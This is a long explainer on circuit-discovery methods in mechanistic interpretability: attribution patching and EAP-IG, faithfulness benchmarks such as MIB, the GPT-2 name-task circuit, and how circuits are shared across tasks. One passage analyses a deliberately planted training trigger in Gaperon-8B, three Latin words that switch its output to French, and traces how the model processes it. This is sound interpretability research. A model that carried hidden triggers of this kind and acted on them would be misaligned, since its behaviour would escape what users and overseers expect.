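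Path patching separates component A's direct effect from its effect through another component, B, by changing A's contribution to a single target. Because component outputs add up in the residual stream, the researcher can replace A's term in the sum that the target receives and leave it unchanged everywhere else. If patching only the direct path from A to the logits changes the score, A does not act solely through B.

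GPT-2 small has 32,491 such direct paths, or edges, and testing each one takes a separate run for every prompt. The total time grows quickly with model size, because larger models have more edges and each run takes longer.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Nanda introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all activations together. For a denoising patch, the estimate is:

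effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

If an activation is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and the gradient is 2, the patch should raise the score by about (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. For a vector, the dot means multiplying each entry's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products.

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, with a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times fewer. It works fairly well for the output of a single head, where the change is small, and badly for the whole residual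 stream. Nanda presents it as a way to find candidates that researchers then check with activation patching.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges, which gave edge attribution patching, or EAP. For the edge from A to B, it estimates how much the clean score would change if the researcher corrupted that edge:

effect of edge ≈ (A′ − A) · g(clean)

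Here A and A′ are A's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to B's input. EAP was much faster than ACDC, an automated search that uses real patches, and it identified known circuits better. Syed and colleagues called EAP's better identification surprising, because EAP only approximates what ACDC measures. They suggested running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

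### Where the straight line fails

A gradient describes the score only near the point where the researcher computes it. Suppose an activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 10 on the clean one. The score stays at −2 until the activation reaches 3, rises steadily to 4 as the activation goes from 3 to 7, and then stays at 4. Corrupting the activation would lower the score by 6 points. But the score is flat around 10, so the gradient there is zero and EAP estimates no effect.

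Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of input words. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averages them:

effect of edge ≈ (A′ − A) · average of g(x₁), g(x₂), …, g(xₘ)

where xₖ = corrupted input + (k/m) × (clean input − corrupted input)

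The inputs here are the vectors of the prompts' tokens, so halfway along the path, the model processes a blend of "key" and "keys". In the invented example, suppose the activation moves evenly from 0 to 10 along this path. With five steps, it takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slope is 1.5 at 4 and 6 and zero at the other values, so the average is 0.6. Multiplying by −10 gives −6, the true effect. Real functions are less simple, but Hanna and colleagues found five steps were enough. With five steps, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, and the number of steps does not grow with the number of edges.

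Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small and found that EAP's blind spot badly affected its circuits for subject-verb agreement, which did not work at all until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP block, without which little else in the model works. EAP-IG gave this edge a high score. On the name task, however, with the logit difference as the score, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

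On every task, EAP-IG's estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, but the individual errors were still large. EAP-IG ranked the full set of edges no better than EAP did, but it was better at ranking the few dozen most important ones. The scores are therefore better for choosing edges than for estimating how much each one matters, and different scoring methods can choose quite different edges.

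EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. In the clean run, the model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at blended inputs, where they are generally not zero.

EAP-IG is the recommended default in the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), which also offers EAP-GP, a later variant that takes about twice as much compute and may help where the straight path crosses flat regions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used RelP, another later variant that takes less compute. RelP treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier, set to the value that step had on the given prompt, and needs only one backward pass. On four agreement datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, it beat integrated gradients, which used ten backward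 passes, in almost every setting.

All of these comparisons began with matched prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the corrupted prompt. They collected gradients from several paraphrases of each prompt and looked for directions the paraphrases shared, assuming that differences between them reflect wording. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the resulting rankings did about as well as those from EAP and EAP-IG, or better. They still used corrupted activations to test the rankings.

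### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn edge scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which builds the circuit step by step, because it gave more faithful circuits. They then removed components with no incoming edges in the circuit, because these receive only corrupted input, and components with no outgoing edges, because these cannot affect the answer.

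To test the circuit, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but corrupts every edge outside it. Each component receives the current output of an earlier component if the circuit contains the edge between them, and otherwise that component's output from the corrupted run. Faithfulness has the same form as recovery:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If a circuit of 300 edges scores 3.1 on the agreement prompt, its faithfulness is (3.1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 85%. In their later study of formal and functional tasks, Hanna and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that reached 85%. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used a threshold of 80% and a binary search over circuit sizes from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. There is no natural cut-off, because faithfulness rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 100% as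 the circuit adds many edges that each matter very little.

Ignoring the sign of the scores keeps edges that work against the right answer, which are also part of how the model behaves. Suppose the helpful edges add 9 points to the corrupted score and the harmful ones subtract 3, giving the gap of 6. A circuit with only the helpful edges would have a faithfulness of 150%. It would do better at agreement than the model, but would describe the model less accurately than a circuit that also included the harmful edges.

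High faithfulness shows that the circuit is sufficient, not that it is necessary. If the model has backup components outside the circuit, corrupting the circuit while leaving the rest of the model clean may hardly lower the score.

### Connections or whole components

A circuit can consist of selected edges or of selected components with all their edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges. It feeds the MLP block in its own layer, the logits, and every head and MLP block in the 11 later layers. Each of those heads counts three times because it has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. If only five of the 409 edges matter for agreement, a circuit made of edges can keep just those five, while one made of components has to keep them all, which is 1.3% of the model's edges for this head alone.

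A circuit with 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small has about 325 edges, enough to include all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks. A circuit that did so would be small measured in edges but would cover the whole model measured in components. Corrupting its edges would be a precise intervention, but ablating every component it touches would disable the whole model. Claims that a circuit is small, or that two circuits overlap, therefore depend on whether the researchers counted edges or components.

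### How well the methods score

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four models and four kinds of task: the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The corrupted prompts are fixed, and part of the test data is secret.

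MIB doesn't set a threshold for faithfulness. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and draws a curve. One score, CPR, is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 100%, and lower is better. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A component counts as all its outgoing edges. These are some of the CMD results:

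| What the method scores | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges at random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Edges, by real patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Edges, by EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Edges, by EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Components, by attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

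EAP-IG did best on average. Methods that select whole components did much worse, largely because each component counts as so many edges. The type of ablation also mattered. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD was 0.03 with replacement activations from the corrupted prompts, but 0.29 with average activations. This comparison somewhat favours corrupted prompts, since MIB itself uses them to test circuits.

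The poor result for real patching on Qwen is harder to explain, because EAP and EAP-IG only estimate the effects that real patching measures. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real patching to save time. They also point out that it tests edges one at a time, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when thousands change together.

Later entries improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and chose the rest by absolute score. It also replaced greedy search with integer linear programming, an optimisation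 method, and its CMD results were especially good.

The largest improvement came from learning the edge scores through training. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every edge an adjustable score and picks a random circuit size at each training step. It partly corrupts the edges that rank too low to be included at that size, then adjusts the scores so that the model still favours the right answer. This method, MAttr, reached an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

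But matching the model exactly gives a CPR of only 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, as in the invented case of 150%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that logit differences have no upper limit, so a huge value at one circuit size can make up for failure at another. They also note that large circuits dominate the score, so a method that does well with small ones may not get a high CPR. They propose measuring instead how often small circuits still favour the right answer. On this measure, MAttr beat or nearly matched integrated gradients, depending on the units.

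In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's published circuits on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. They subtracted each CMD from 1 and summed the results, so a perfect method would score 12. MAttr scored 1.0, and their own method, JuntaLearner, scored 9.1. Like MAttr, JuntaLearner learns its ranking by training, but it corrupts groups of components inside the candidate circuit rather than everything outside it. However, MAttr's circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

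Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared methods on attention heads alone, using five tasks in each of three models. Their faithfulness score gives small circuits more weight and no credit for exceeding the model. Real patching of one head at a time, with heads ranked from most helpful to most harmful, averaged 0.59. JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model also averaged 0.59, MAttr averaged 0.58, and EAP-IG with the same kind of ranking averaged 0.48. On Llama 3.1 8B, patching every head took 97 minutes on the slowest task, and training JuntaLearner took about 15.

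## Studies that assign roles to individual components

A faithful circuit shows which components matter for a task, but not what each one does. Suppose that ablating one attention head lowers the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 2 after "The keys on the cabinet". Several roles would explain the drop. The head might copy the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, copy the noun itself, or mark where the subject is so that a later head can find it.

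### From an effect to a role

Researchers can choose between such explanations by first locating the head with patching or ablation and then tracing what it reads and writes. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. The better the match, the more the head attends to the position the key came from. It then collects information (the values) from the positions it attends to and adds the result to the residual stream. The attention pattern shows where the head gets its information, the weights show how it transforms that information, and path patching shows which later components use the result.

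The third step is to predict the outcome of an untried intervention, and the fourth is to carry it out. Without this test, a role label may only describe the effects that suggested it. If the head copies only number, moving its activation from "The dogs near the tree" into the run on "The key on the cabinet" should raise the logit for "are", while moving it from "The dog near the tree" should change little. The proposed role is wrong if the first patch does nothing or if both patches have the same effect. Quirke's clock-arithmetic head failed a test of this kind.

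### The circuit for the name task

The best-known attempt to assign a role to every part of a circuit is the study of the name task by Wang and colleagues. Their circuit, which suppresses the repeated name and outputs the other, has 26 heads in seven classes. These are the proposed roles in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
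| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" into the output |
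| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the answer when the name movers cannot |

The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. For three heads in the late layers, this sharply reduced the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". These heads attended mainly to the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

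To test whether the "name mover" heads copy names, the researchers took the vector for a name after the first MLP block, passed it through a head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence for the label because the test doesn't depend on the attention pattern that suggested it. Two other heads instead lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

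The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching into their queries identified four heads, and disrupting these made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. To find out what these heads pass on, they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with a different repeated name, a different position for its first occurrence, or both. The table gives the resulting lead of "Mary" over "John":

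| Repeated name in the patched output | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position was enough to change the answer, while reversing the name only halved the lead. A simple formula fits all six results:

lead ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal lead, so two numbers account for six measurements fairly well. However, the researchers fitted the formula to these same results and did not use it here to predict a new experiment.

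The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Earlier research had described induction heads as continuing repeated patterns by raising the logit for B after A B … A. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of the four induction heads do this on random tokens. In the name task, however, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". A label that is correct for one task therefore may not describe what the same head contributes to another. The researchers did not have time to check in the weights how these heads produce the position signal.

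### Backup heads and tests of the whole circuit

When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They called the eight of these heads with the largest effects backup name movers. Four behaved much like the name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and the other two attended mainly to "John". The eight heads therefore share an effect after the ablation but do not all perform the same operation.

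The first of three tests of the complete circuit measured faithfulness. With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this test could not show whether those heads belonged in the circuit.

A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads. A circuit that omits a backup pathway is incomplete, because removing the shared heads breaks the circuit but not the model. The name-task circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit's lead differed from the model's by up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal lead.

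A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. Ablating a backup head alone may do nothing, so for each head the researchers looked for a group of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. With that group removed, ablating the head changed the lead by at least 1% of its normal size in every case. This test is lenient because the researchers could choose the most revealing group for each head.

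The study also did not explain what the MLP blocks do. The model could still do the task with any one block removed, except the first, but not with all the later blocks removed together.

### What later work changed

Other methods have largely found the same heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) split activations into contributions from different sources instead of patching them, and recovered all three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backup heads. This agreement is only partly independent, because the analysis partly followed Wang and colleagues in choosing which word positions to search. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also found close agreement using learned features, which are patterns of activation that a second network extracts, but it found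 subtle differences depending on which name came first.

The role assigned to the negative name movers has changed more. Wang and colleagues had speculated that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), across ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. This rule explained 76.9% of the head's impact.

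Copy suppression is a better label because it specifies when the head should act, which is only when earlier components predict a repeated token. This fits an earlier result from the name task, where head 10.7 stopped harming the correct answer and slightly helped it after Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. Copy suppression also explained 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on one narrow task.

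Unusual prompts have shown that descriptions of other roles are incomplete. When both names occur twice, GPT-2 small has to suppress one of them. Nainani and colleagues found that one of the previous-token heads attended much more to whichever name came first, and they suggest that this helps determine which name the model suppresses. The label "previous-token head" does not imply a preference for the first name.

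Reproducing the model's mistakes is an even harder test for a circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected the rare sentences on which GPT-2 small chose the wrong name. The published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of its correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. On most of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit chose the right name.

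The researchers next searched for missing heads and added 63 combinations of a head and a word position to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

Some of the restored heads carried information about the object that changes hands. In the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. The circuit then gave the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The S-inhibition heads therefore respond to the object as well as the repeated name. The role proposed for these heads still explains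 most correct answers, but it leaves out the object's influence, which can determine the answer in difficult cases.

It is less clear whether the roles carry over to other models. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer attended to neither name. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined six models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1, and looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream instead of individual heads. Removing these directions reduced performance to between 0.52 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, whereas removing random directions left it at 1. This suggests a compact representation supports the task, but doesn't show what role each head plays in producing it.

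### Roles based on two measurements

One way to assign roles is to measure each head's effect under two conditions and compare the results. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, did this by patching at two kinds of position. They gave five models worked examples and invented problems made of facts and rules about letters. If A is a known fact and Rule 4 derives D from A, the model should write A, then Rule 4, then D. The models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to stop adding premises, and choosing which rule to apply.

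The researchers used five kinds of corruption, which changed a fact, the conditions of a rule, the content of a rule, a premise the model had already chosen, or the search order in the examples. They called a head a reading head if patching it at the altered words restored the original decision, and a decision head if patching it just before the decision did so. Reading heads were in earlier layers than decision heads. For each decision, the researchers patched the top 30 decision heads, about 3% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This recovered nearly all of the effect for choosing premises and rules, and 60% to 85% for stopping. Patching most groups of reading heads recovered much less, perhaps because many heads carry the same information.

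Next, the researchers set the outputs of the most important reading and decision heads to zero, again about 3% of the total. The models' accuracy on individual reasoning steps fell to nearly zero, although they still wrote in the right format. Ablating random heads from the same layers did far less damage.

This shows that the heads matter for deduction, but not that deduction is their role. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, though by less. On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false reasoning problems, accuracy with ordinary step-by-step prompts fell almost to zero, far below chance, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the damaged model could no longer read the information in the problem. Some of the heads may therefore retrieve information from any prompt. The researchers describe the heads as important for deduction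 but not exclusive to it. Several had more than one role; in Llama, for example, one head helped choose both premises and rules.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, instead compared effects on two answers. They studied questions that require two facts, such as who leads the football coach Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. The intermediate answer, Portugal, is called the bridge entity. The corrupted prompt replaced Santos with Lionel Messi, which changed both the country and its leader. The researchers restored each of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads and 36 MLP blocks in turn, and measured how far this recovered the bridge entity and the final answer across 100 cases.

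Zhao and colleagues labelled each head that recovered at least 1% of either the bridge effect or the final effect. They called a head "bridge-dominant" if it recovered more than twice as much of the bridge effect as of the final effect, and "final-dominant" if the reverse was true. Of the 54 heads that qualified, 14 were bridge-dominant, 9 were final-dominant and 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for bridge-dominant heads and 31 for final-dominant heads, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016). The researchers describe these labels as "causal functional biases" and do not claim that the heads form separate modules.

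Even that wording may be too strong for the bridge heads. The researchers measured recovery of "Portugal" on a separate question that asked only for Santos's country. A bridge-dominant head therefore helps the model name the country when a prompt asks for it, but it may not do so during the two-step question, which the model might answer through a direct association between Santos and Portugal's leader. A better test would use the two-step question and change only the supposed bridge information from Portugal to Argentina. If the final answer did not move towards Argentina's leader, the label would be wrong.

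The study's practical results support the circuit more than the labels given to its heads. When the researchers updated facts by training only the parts of GPT-2 Large in the circuit, the model answered 67.7% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 15.1% after they trained an equal number of random connections. But the training did not distinguish between bridge-dominant and final-dominant heads.

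### Roles for stages and groups of heads

Sometimes no single head has a large effect, so researchers assign a role to a whole stage of processing. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during training. The trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens) that make the model switch from English to French. The researchers measured the switch by subtracting the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens.

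They describe three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The middle layers then carry the signal forward, and the MLP block in the last layer converts it into French, with a recovery of about 63%.

The first stage has the clearest support. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, the effects of the individual heads disappeared. Rearranging whole words mattered much less. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 70% of the time in the sixth. These results fit the idea that the heads assemble each word from its tokens and then combine the words mostly regardless of their order.

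The evidence for the middle stage is harder to interpret. Probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the signal as English through much of the middle layers, yet corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions unrelated to ordinary French. But they also found no stable direction for French in many of those layers, which leaves little to compare the signal with. Corrupting the last position also removes both the trigger signal and everything else the model needs to predict the next word.

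How the researchers corrupted the trigger affected where the first stage seemed to begin. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they corrupted the trigger with noise, but 47% when they replaced it with common English words. In layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. The attention heads in layer 17 had an average recovery of 22%, but removing them did not reliably stop the switch. The researchers reasonably left the role of these heads open.

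Other studies group heads by how widely they matter. *Contextual entrainment* is a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. For example, putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before "The capital of China is" makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Earlier research had attributed this tendency largely to different heads for different relations, such as capitals or colours.

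Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested 19 relations from four families in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the correct answer's lead after a distractor had reduced it, first for each relation and then for all relations together. Of the 80 heads in the combined set, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. Ablating the combined set scored 1.46 on a scale where 1 means undoing the distractor's whole effect. Single-relation sets averaged 1.40, and random sets had almost no effect.

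The researchers then formed three groups with no heads in common: global heads (G), additional heads for a family of relations (F), and additional heads for a single relation (S). They ablated the groups in different combinations and fitted this formula:

change in lead ≈ −0.25 + 2.94G + 1.01F + 1.16S

Each letter is 1 if the researchers ablated that group and 0 otherwise. By this formula, ablating all three groups should raise the correct answer's lead by about 4.85 logits. The formula explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and adding interactions between the groups raised this only to 57.8%. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

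Additive effects do not show that the groups have different roles, because dividing many heads that all did the same job into three groups could produce the same pattern. Better evidence for some specialisation is that heads found on one relation worked best on it. They scored 0.51 above the average set on that relation, 0.07 above average on other relations in the same family, and 0.05 below average on relations in other families. Zheng and Shi state that the groups "are not independent modules".

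Harmful copying also seems to be only part of what the global heads do. Ablating them often raised the correct answer's lead above its level without a distractor, so ablation did more than cancel the distraction. Replacing their activations with those from the prompt without the distractor restored 60% of the lost lead. On tasks that require a model to use its prompt, such as learning a new mapping from examples, ablation reduced the share of prompts with the correct answer among the model's top ten tokens from 66.9% to 61.0%. This suggests that some of the same heads also help the model use relevant context.

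## Comparing the circuits of different tasks

Finding a circuit for one task does not show whether its parts serve only that task. The heads that copy "Mary" into the output might copy any word that the rest of the model directs their attention to. Researchers can test this by tracing circuits for several tasks in the same model and comparing them.

### One procedure in two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines whether a model also uses the name-task circuit for a task with different words and grammar. In the coloured objects task, the prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and includes a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Small does this poorly, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it has much the same name-task circuit.

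They found nearly the same procedure in both tasks. Some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later heads copy a word from the prompt into the output. The tasks differ in how the model directs the copying heads. In the name task, S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In the coloured objects task, "content gatherer" heads collect the words "color" and "pencil" from the question and steer the copying heads towards the right answer. When the researchers stopped three content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the level of guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads left accuracy at 49.9%.

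Counting the most important 2% of heads for each task, the circuits for the name task and coloured objects shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, four belonged only to the name task and three only to coloured objects. The 78% excludes the MLP blocks, which the researchers did not patch. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much, since the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the name-task circuit.

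The S-inhibition heads were active in the coloured objects task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly harmed performance. To test the similarity further, Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit work as it does in the name task. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name-task circuit. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than the 78% overlap in heads, since two tasks could use the same heads in different ways.

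### Two measures that can disagree

The 78% is an overlap, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either:

overlap = parts in both A and B / parts in A or B

Cross-task faithfulness instead measures how well task A's circuit performs task B. The formula is the same as for ordinary faithfulness, (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), but all three scores come from task B's prompts. Only the list of parts to keep comes from task A, and no activations move between tasks.

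The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose that a subject-verb agreement circuit and a pronoun circuit have 100 edges each, and that the full model scores 4 on clean pronoun prompts and −2 on corrupted ones. These are invented results for two models:

| | Shared edges | Overlap | Pronoun score with the agreement circuit | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 20/180 = 0.11 | 3 | 83% |
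| Model 2 | 90 | 90/110 = 0.82 | −2 | 0% |

In model 1, the 20 shared edges account for most of each circuit's effect, and the other edges contribute little. In model 2, the agreement circuit lacks one edge that everything else in the pronoun circuit depends on. In a real example, EAP's circuits shared most of their components with circuits found by actual patching, but were often less faithful than those from EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues therefore concluded that measuring overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness.

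Overlap also has the same value in both directions, even when transfer does not. If a circuit of 100 edges lies wholly inside one of 1,000, their overlap is only 0.1. Researchers therefore sometimes also report recall, the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains. Here, recall is 100% for the smaller circuit's edges and 10% for the larger's.

### Circuits that contain or complete one another

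Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer to edit strings of symbols, so they knew exactly how the tasks were related. For example, repeating ABC gives ABCABC, which includes a copy of the original. The circuit for the repeat task copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the circuit for the copy task never repeated a string correctly. The overlap between these two circuits was 0.27. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more with one another, between 0.36 and 0.42, yet none of them solved more than 27% of the problems in either of the other two tasks.

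One-way transfer also occurs in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), the circuit for detecting approximate repeats fully handled exact ones, while the circuits for exact repeats only partly handled approximate ones. One would expect this if the harder task uses the easier task's mechanism and adds to it.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits. One of their tasks, called echo, copies a string and adds its last symbol again, so that ABC becomes ABCC. The repeating circuit did this correctly 6% of the time and the reversing circuit never did, but the merged circuit did it 78% of the time. However, the merged circuit reversed only 10% of strings correctly, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone. If the circuits were self-contained modules, merging them should have preserved both abilities. The result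 also depends on which circuit supplies the average activations for everything outside the merged circuit. The model had 58 million parameters and had learned only string editing.

### Shared mechanisms for grammar

Linguists often treat constructions that look different as instances of one underlying pattern. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested whether models process different filler-gap dependencies with a shared mechanism. In these dependencies, a word such as "who" stands in for something missing later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete because "who" serves as the object of "liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object.

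The researchers patched between such pairs in seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses. In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads mattered in all seven, and three of those heads mattered most. A control task about capital cities, with a similar distance between the key words, gave a different pattern. During training, the model developed the shared mechanism at different speeds for different constructions. The pattern for embedded questions, as in the example above, was almost final by step 4,000, while the pattern for a construction about 15 times rarer had not reached that point by step 10,000.

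Kumon and Yanaka found no such common mechanism for negative polarity items, words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context, such as a negation or question. The most important components varied across eight contexts.

The three filler-gap heads are shared across constructions, but they may also be involved in other kinds of grammar. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the heads' outputs, the model's performance stayed the same or improved on most kinds of filler-gap sentence, and it improved on several other kinds of grammar, including negative polarity. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track hierarchical structure in general.

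*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. A unit is a single entry in the residual stream after some layer. For each phenomenon, the study selected the 1% of units whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. No unit in any model belonged to all 67 sets. Phenomena from different types of agreement, such as a verb with its subject or "herself" with the person it refers to, shared 15% to 23% of their units on average. They shared 6% to 8% with phenomena other than agreement, compared with 1% expected by chance.

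Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models. But when they replaced nouns or verbs to change the meaning and not the grammar, the units that responded still had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not far below 15%. Their causal evidence is also limited, because they did not ablate the units that types of agreement share. They ablated only each phenomenon's own units, which lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

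In this study, filler-gap constructions shared only 13% of their units, whereas Kumon and Yanaka found shared heads. Both results can be right, because one head writes to many entries of the residual stream. Two constructions may therefore use the same head while different entries respond most strongly. The studies also used different models.

### Formal and functional tasks

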